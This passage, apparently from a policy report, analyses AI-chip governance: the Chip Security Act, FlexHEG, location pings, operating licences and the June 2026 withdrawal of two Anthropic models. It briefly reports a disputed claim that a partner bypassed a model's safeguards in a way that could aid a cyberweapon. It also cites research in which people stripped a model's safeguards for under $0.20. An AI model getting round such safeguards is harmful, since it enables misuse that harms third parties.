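| RAND's offline licensing | Chips sold under an export exemption | The US government | Keeping frontier training away from rivals |
| CNAS's security module | All high-performance data-centre AI chips | The US government | More precise export controls |
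| FlexHEG under a treaty | Most data-centre AI chips in every member state | The member states together | Limits that bind all sides |

The Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". It would not apply to an American laboratory training any model on chips in the United States.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* starts from a different problem, which is that no outside body is trusted by all the major powers to oversee limits on AI. FlexHEG is meant to take the place of such a body, with rules that bind the states that write them. O'Gara and colleagues fall in between. They want developers to be able to prove that they follow safety rules, but they also think operating licences could be useful for dealing with less trusted actors.

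Even FlexHEG doesn't settle whether the leading country stays ahead. Aarne and Petrie describe two guarantees a leader might offer. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would give up much of its advantage, for example by letting other states run its best models privately on their own protected chips, or by giving them a veto over new frontier training runs. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it would keep most of its advantage but prove that it wasn't deploying weapons that threaten others. Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, but a trailing state might refuse it because it could be too weak to object by the time somebody developed an unforeseen weapon.

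### Why safety groups and China hawks support the same bill

FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group in Washington, endorsed the Chip Security Act in March on the grounds that the US is in "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, but its campaign arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, makes much the same case for the Act. The fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* discusses the Chinese military, human rights abuses and smuggling, and argues that chips "decide the AI race", but has almost nothing on AI systems escaping human control.

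The alliance makes sense because both sides need to know where the chips are. Hawks need this to enforce export bans, while safety groups need it because a limit on AI development does little if developers can hide their chips. Safety groups may have chosen national-security arguments because they persuade more members of Congress, so that choice is weak evidence of what the groups care about most.

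Safety advocates and hawks have different aims for American companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted mandatory independent audits. A location check on exported chips would not help achieve either. Hawks have less reason to want such rules, which could slow American developers. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) calls America's lead "real but fragile". A conservative coalition made a similar case in August. In *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, Griswold, Hammond and Chartan warned that the current controls might prove "entirely inadequate" unless Congress strengthened them.

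An agreement with China would strain the alliance more, because the US would have to accept limits it couldn't remove alone. Some politicians hope to pursue both purposes at once. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, urged Donald Trump to seek closer coordination with China on AI testing and incident reporting, and argued that America could strengthen its technological leadership at the same time. That is plausible for incident reports, which don't require either country to give up much, but the leading country would give up more under a limit on training.

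### Would stopping diversion slow the race or sharpen it?

The main safety argument for stopping diversion is that if China has fewer chips, American developers have a bigger lead and can use some of that time to proceed more cautiously. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 provide about a third of the AI computing power in China. If China's compute doubles every nine months, as the world's does, losing a third of it would put the country about five months further behind.

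Five months could be enough to run more safety tests or fix a serious fault. But American developers also race one another, and a bigger lead over China doesn't make any of them slow down. The safety benefit therefore depends heavily on domestic rules like those the September letter asked for, because without them developers could use the extra time to get further ahead.

Stopping diversion could also make the race more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. A leading state that expects to win also has less reason to sign an agreement. Supporters can reply that the controls give the US something to trade in negotiations.

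Both effects are probably small for location checks alone, because the checks would enforce a ban that already exists, and five months is a modest change when the US already has about five times as much AI supercomputing power as China. An operating licence that let Washington stop chips inside China would be much more provocative.

The Chinese government states its objections in terms of trade and security. In July 2026, as members of Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its H20 chip. Joint control of the governance features might ease the worry about backdoors in chips China can buy, but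 it wouldn't resolve the supply-chain complaint, which is about chips it can't buy.

### Can joint control grow out of American control?

FlexHEG's designers hope so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sketches a path that begins with export controls:

1. AI companies' demand for security and US export rules pay for the first versions.
2. Governments require the technology at sensitive data centres, where ordinary use exposes its flaws.
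3. After a serious incident, rival governments adopt the existing system as a stopgap.
4. They inspect the design together and develop a replacement that both sides trust.

The plan relied on US export rules from January 2025 for some of its early support. Those rules set security requirements for foreign data centres running advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned them. The Chip Security Act would create demand for location checks, which are only a small part of FlexHEG.

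The objection is that American control could discredit the technology before anyone tries to share it. If the United States had spent years using a feature to enforce a ban on China, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that the same feature could be used impartially.

Much of the engineering knowledge would still carry over. Years of location checks would show how often chips in permitted locations fail the checks and how smugglers evade them, and both countries could use that information without trusting each other's keys. Trust is harder to carry over, and a unilateral off-switch would probably damage it far more than a location check would. A government that wants to keep joint use possible should therefore start with reporting features and let foreign engineers test them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes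 an effort to build an open-source prototype for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype would not meet all of the paper's security requirements, but researchers in both countries could afford to build one and try to break it.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The most serious objection applies to both purposes. Whoever can restrict the world's AI chips has power over everyone who uses them, and could abuse that power to spy on people, pressure other countries or punish a company. The US government showed in June 2026 how it uses the powers it already has.

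On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

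The order probably relied on export rules that let BIS impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier that month, a presidential order on AI had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

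David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

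On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as reported in Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

Some observers suspected retaliation. In February, Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The government has published no standards for using this power, so retaliation is hard to rule out, though the timing doesn't prove it.

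The Brennan Center (2026), a civil-liberties group, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The blog post *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* objected that the order significantly increased "the centralization of control over advanced computation" and that the administration was increasingly treating AI like a weapon.

### What would chip features add to that power?

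The government didn't need special hardware to have the models withdrawn. Petrie and colleagues had similarly argued in 2024 that a determined government could let only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips, then order those companies to monitor and control their customers.

But the June order worked because the models ran on Anthropic's servers. No company can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded its published weights and are running it on their own chips. A compulsory operating licence for chips would let a government stop them too, but a location check would not.

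If a government had refused all licence renewals for the 18 days that the June order lasted, a foreign data centre with 50,000 chips would have lost the use of about 10,000 under 90-day licences and all of them under weekly licences. This assumes evenly spread expiry dates and no early renewals.

More precise controls could also be easier to abuse. In June, Americans lost access along with foreigners, which probably added to the pressure to lift the order. A feature that could stop only foreign chips would spare American users, so a president would take less political risk by using it.

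Companies could also gain power. With FlexHEG, a developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. This would make theft and misuse harder, but it would also let the developer decide who can run or modify the model.

Gomes argues that most countries can't train their own frontier models, so open-weight models are one of their main routes to independent AI. Gomes would keep the models open and use chip features to limit large computing jobs whose workload can't be verified. That might catch a big training run, but Gomes cites research in which people removed a model's safeguards for less than $0.20. A limit low enough to prevent that would also block a vast amount of ordinary work.

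### Could better designs prevent abuse?

Published designs would let owners look for hidden off-switches. Petrie and colleagues wanted all of FlexHEG's hardware and code to be open, and no chip to report to anyone without its owner's permission. By 2025 they doubted that early versions could offer complete privacy, because officials would still need inspections and a chip register. Openness also doesn't make a rule fair, since a government could publish an off-switch's code and still abuse the switch.

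Shared signing authority would guard against abuse by one government. But Aarne and Petrie note that if every major power had to sign, the one most willing to take risks could block a necessary rule. Majority voting would avoid that deadlock but let some states unite against others. If passing a rule took seven of ten votes, a country with three votes couldn't stop the rest from slowing down the chips it relied on. Neither system would protect citizens from a rule that all the governments wanted.

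Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence could require a signature from only one of several major states. This would protect users around the world, because nobody could disable a company's chips unless all those states refused to sign. But if China were one of them, it could license chips smuggled into the country, and the system would be useless for enforcing American export controls, which is what hawks want it for.

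Designers could also try to make some rules impossible for anyone to change. The chips might reject any update that added a backdoor, but engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers this most likely infeasible in early versions. A simpler approach would let owners decline updates, so that in practice the rules could only become looser, but governments then couldn't force owners to fix security flaws or respond to a new danger. A third option is a permanent "bill of rights" that allows small computations and approved models. If one of those models later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw the permission.

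Features that only report information about a chip avoid many of these problems, because they give governments no direct way to stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a particularly private version, in which the chip contacts a landmark server without identifying itself, works out its own location and signs only a statement that it is in a permitted area. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would preserve privacy.

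Companies may collect far more data than a location check needs, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence. An owner can refuse to send a report, but that freedom means little if the owner could lose its next order of chips by refusing.

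## Can governance features be made law?

Nvidia can stop supplying foreign neoclouds that refuse to install its tracking software. But it could drop that requirement as easily as it adopted it, and other chipmakers don't have to follow it. A law could bind every American chipmaker. The main attempt to pass one is the Chip Security Act. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

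### How the bill changed

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill. Rehman compares the first two versions, and the later changes are in Huizenga's text.

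| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguards due | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS when a safeguard can't rule out diversion | Required, with rules due in 180 days | Required, with rules due in one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger safeguards due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Stronger safeguards, if the study supports them | Required | Optional | Optional |

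The June version also lets the Commerce Department limit which safeguards it will have to require. The department first recommends safeguards to Congress, then has to require them only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations".

If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, the recommendations would be due by 29 July 2027, draft rules by 27 September, and final rules by the end of that year. The first safeguards would be due the same day as the final rules, so if the department used all the time it was allowed, companies would have only about three months to prepare after seeing the draft. That might be enough to install software or arrange an audit, but not to design a new chip.

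Stronger safeguards might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman fears that dangerous AI will arrive before then, and assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines. The department could act before the deadlines, and Rehman wants Americans to press it to do so.

### What would count as compliance?

The June version accepts several kinds of safeguard:

- **Inspections:** periodic audits or inventories at the site the US approved.
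- **Company attestations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary, or another company the department considers reliable.
- **Pings:** timed signals to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods:** anything the department decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country.

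The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept a signed inventory from an American cloud company in London, for example, but require pings from a new reseller in Malaysia.

This flexibility would help the department avoid imposing needless costs, but it also means that the Act might not lead to a governance feature in any chip. The department could legally require companies to detect diversion while relying entirely on inspections and attestations.

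Attestations are the easiest option to abuse because they depend on the honesty of the company that signs them. To use them, an American company must certify that it keeps secure, continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The condition names only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to prove.

Several clauses limit what the Act can require. It can't be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also doesn't apply to chips in the United States or to chips that aren't meant for AI data centres.

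CSIS described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, but the June wording doesn't ban them. After the two-year study, the commerce secretary can choose whether to require stronger safeguards, so a future secretary might argue that using this power to require a restrictive feature isn't following a direction. The sponsors probably don't intend that reading, but a plain ban would have ruled it out.

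Chipmakers also have a possible way out. The department must compare American chips with foreign competitors every year, and it can waive the Act's requirements if three conditions hold:

1. The safeguards place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Other export powers haven't dealt with the problem of untracked foreign chips being available in sufficient volume.

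It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The third condition would be hard to meet soon because Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. That could become easier in the 2030s if Chinese production grows as planned.

### How did it reach the defence bill?

The defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets military policy for the coming year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach proposals to it that might not pass alone. The House passed its $1.1 trillion version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to News Radio 94.3 WSC's *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill* (2026). The vote covered the whole package, so it is weak evidence of how much support chip tracking has.

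House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that Congress was moving towards agreement on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were then pressing for at least four chip-export bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three of them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval.

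The Chip Security Act's two companions are much more restrictive:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also target remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had got the measure into the Senate's defence bill in July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported.
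- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the full defence package might be public within days. Its wording could still differ from Huizenga's June text.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Donald Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. In the same story, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. With Scott's approval, the chance is probably higher.

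However, a measure with support in both parties can still be dropped in the final negotiations. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a different chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the lobbying in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee.

### Was tracking "potentially infeasible"?

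Most of the Act's supporters in Congress want better enforcement of export bans. Warren, a Democrat who backs all three chip measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Scott, a Republican, said at the same hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix. They don't need to settle their many other disagreements about AI policy to support location tracking.

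Opponents come mostly from the chip industry and its allies. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should leave chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

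Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, gave a different account in an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement the requirements. Their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

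Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But it fits what Nvidia has said elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since deployed a version.

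Both claims could be partly true. Nvidia might be able to track its own chips while a smaller chipmaker struggled to, and the industry association represents both. "Feasible" can also mean only that the software runs, and nobody has shown that it can catch determined smugglers across all American chip exports.

Trade associations argued in a letter that the technology should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The objection is a good reply to a demand for complete proof, but it doesn't justify requiring pings everywhere at once. Under the June version, the department could start in the countries with the highest risk of diversion and expand if the results were good.

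### How did Nvidia's position change?

In May 2025, the month lawmakers introduced the Act, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of AI chip smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. If that had been true, a law to detect smuggling would have had little purpose.

On 1 December 2026, Huang admitted under oath to House investigators that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Serrano, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee in public that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

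In his written statement, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. He wrote that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he called for industry and government to work together. Nvidia has also created the post of vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

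This is a large change, but it isn't an endorsement of a tracking law. In his statement, Huang says the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply "whatever the policy outcome". At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, and suggested that Huang was now claiming to support it. Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which already runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, may matter more than the company's testimony. The June version of the Act requires safeguards that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and the software's deployment will make it hard for chipmakers to argue that nothing suitable exists. The Commerce Department would still have to decide whether software and servers run by the seller are trustworthy enough.

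### Does Congress accept reporting but reject restriction?

Foster's proposals suggest that it does. In 2025 he planned a start-up check for unlicensed chips, Reuters reported. The Act he now cosponsors omits that check, requires only a way to detect diversion, and includes the clause about kill switches.

Lawmakers have left restrictive features out of their bills, but this is thin evidence that they oppose them. Congress hasn't voted on a compulsory operating licence for AI chips, so nobody knows how many members would oppose one. Some may have left restrictive features out because tracking software exists and tamper-resistant licences don't. A lawmaker could favour licences and still see no point in requiring them within a year.

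Reporting has been controversial too. The industry association fought the tracking mandate itself, and successive drafts made it slower and less strict. Nvidia accepted tracking only after it had wide support in Congress. The House committee approved its version in March, months before the hearings, so anger at Nvidia can't explain all of the support, but it may well explain why leaders agreed to the measures in the autumn.

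The other chip measures also show that Congress has no general objection to restrictions. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales is far harsher for a Chinese buyer than a chip that needs a licence. But a ban only blocks new sales, whereas a faulty licence system could shut down a data centre that is already running. Lawmakers seem much more willing to restrict who may buy a chip than to let anyone switch it off after the sale.

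This is discouraging for people who hoped governance features would replace broad bans. If all three measures pass, American chipmakers will have to make their exports traceable and will no longer be able to sell their best chips to China. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would consider whether export rules could be more flexible for chips with safeguards, but it would be doing so while Congress was tightening the main ban.

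### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster intends to try again in 2027 with a stricter bill. He told MIT Technology Review that it would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and that the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this outline but does not specify who would issue the licences, how long they would last, or whether they would cover chips in the United States.

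The plan's effectiveness would depend on those details. If a chip needed permission only when it first connected, a smuggler could activate it in Malaysia and then move it to China. Preventing this would require the chip to renew its licence regularly or prove its location each time it reconnected. But regular renewals would bring back the risk of outages for honest owners.

The Chip Security Act wouldn't prevent Congress from passing Foster's plan, because its clause about kill switches governs only how people read that Act. If several years of location checks under the Act showed that officials could find smuggled chips but not stop anyone from using them, the case for licences would be stronger. But if the checks deterred most smuggling, lawmakers would have less reason to accept the risks.

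Timing is the bigger obstacle. Suppose Congress passed Foster's bill in the next defence package, in December 2027. Chipmakers could add a simple licence check to firmware fairly quickly, but smugglers would have a strong incentive to remove it. A check built into new silicon would probably not ship before 2030.

### What would BIS need to enforce the Act?

The June version would give the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, new powers to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The department could also require information from anyone involved in making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Breaking the rules would count as a violation of existing export law.

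But the department wouldn't have to keep the record. Rehman thinks it should, and the argument is persuasive, since location checks depend on such records. Huizenga's text also provides no money or staff for the work.

BIS's workload could be heavy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If half went abroad and one in 1,000 persistently failed its check by accident, one year's exports would produce about 3,000 false alarms. The ten extra officials that the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need would each have to investigate about 300 a year, or more than one every working day. They would also have to look for real smugglers, write the rules, consult the public and supervise audits.

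The office's estimate of $12 million over 2026–2031 is about $200,000 a year for each official. That would leave little for mock attacks on the safeguards or for inspectors' travel. BIS could save work by making chipmakers investigate failures first, but it would then depend on companies that profit from the sales. It would still need at least some engineers to test the companies' claims and some inspectors who could visit sites without relying on the seller.

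Enforcement also depends on whether the commerce secretary wants it. The secretary would choose the safeguards, decide which companies were reliable, and control the waiver. At the hearing, Warren criticised the government as well as Nvidia for letting chips reach China. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Congress can demand reports and testimony, but it would struggle to force a reluctant secretary to choose strict safeguards.

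### Would other countries adopt the same rules?

Other countries wouldn't need to pass matching laws, because the Act's requirements would apply to American chips wherever exporters sent them. A data centre in Germany or Japan would have to accept whatever safeguard BIS chose for it or risk losing its supply of chips. Since no allied vendor comes close to Nvidia, separate German or Japanese mandates would cover few additional chips.

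BIS would still want allied governments' help, particularly to inspect sites and prosecute smugglers. Local privacy laws could be an obstacle. The June version requires draft rules to explain how the safeguards would work in countries that restrict the movement of data, and to allow flexibility where necessary. For example, a company might keep detailed records locally and send BIS only the result of each location check. Allies would probably accept that more readily than a constant stream of data to Nvidia or BIS.

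The MATCH Act indirectly indicates how Washington might deal with reluctant allies. Faisal reports that it would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators also softened the servicing rules so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned outright. China is expected to provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year. Allies might also bargain over chip safeguards, but they have less at stake because tracking Nvidia's chips doesn't take revenue from Dutch or Japanese manufacturers.

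A mandate that also bound the United States and China would be much harder to achieve. The Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to the figures Gomes gives. It also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself. Rehman suggests that a compulsory record of exported chips could later help verify a treaty, but it would leave out most of the computing power that a treaty would need to limit.

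China would presumably refuse to let foreigners check its chips unless the United States accepted the same checks at home. To accept them, Congress would have to pass a law that applied to American AI companies and let a foreign government see some of the results. None of the three measures in the defence bill does that.
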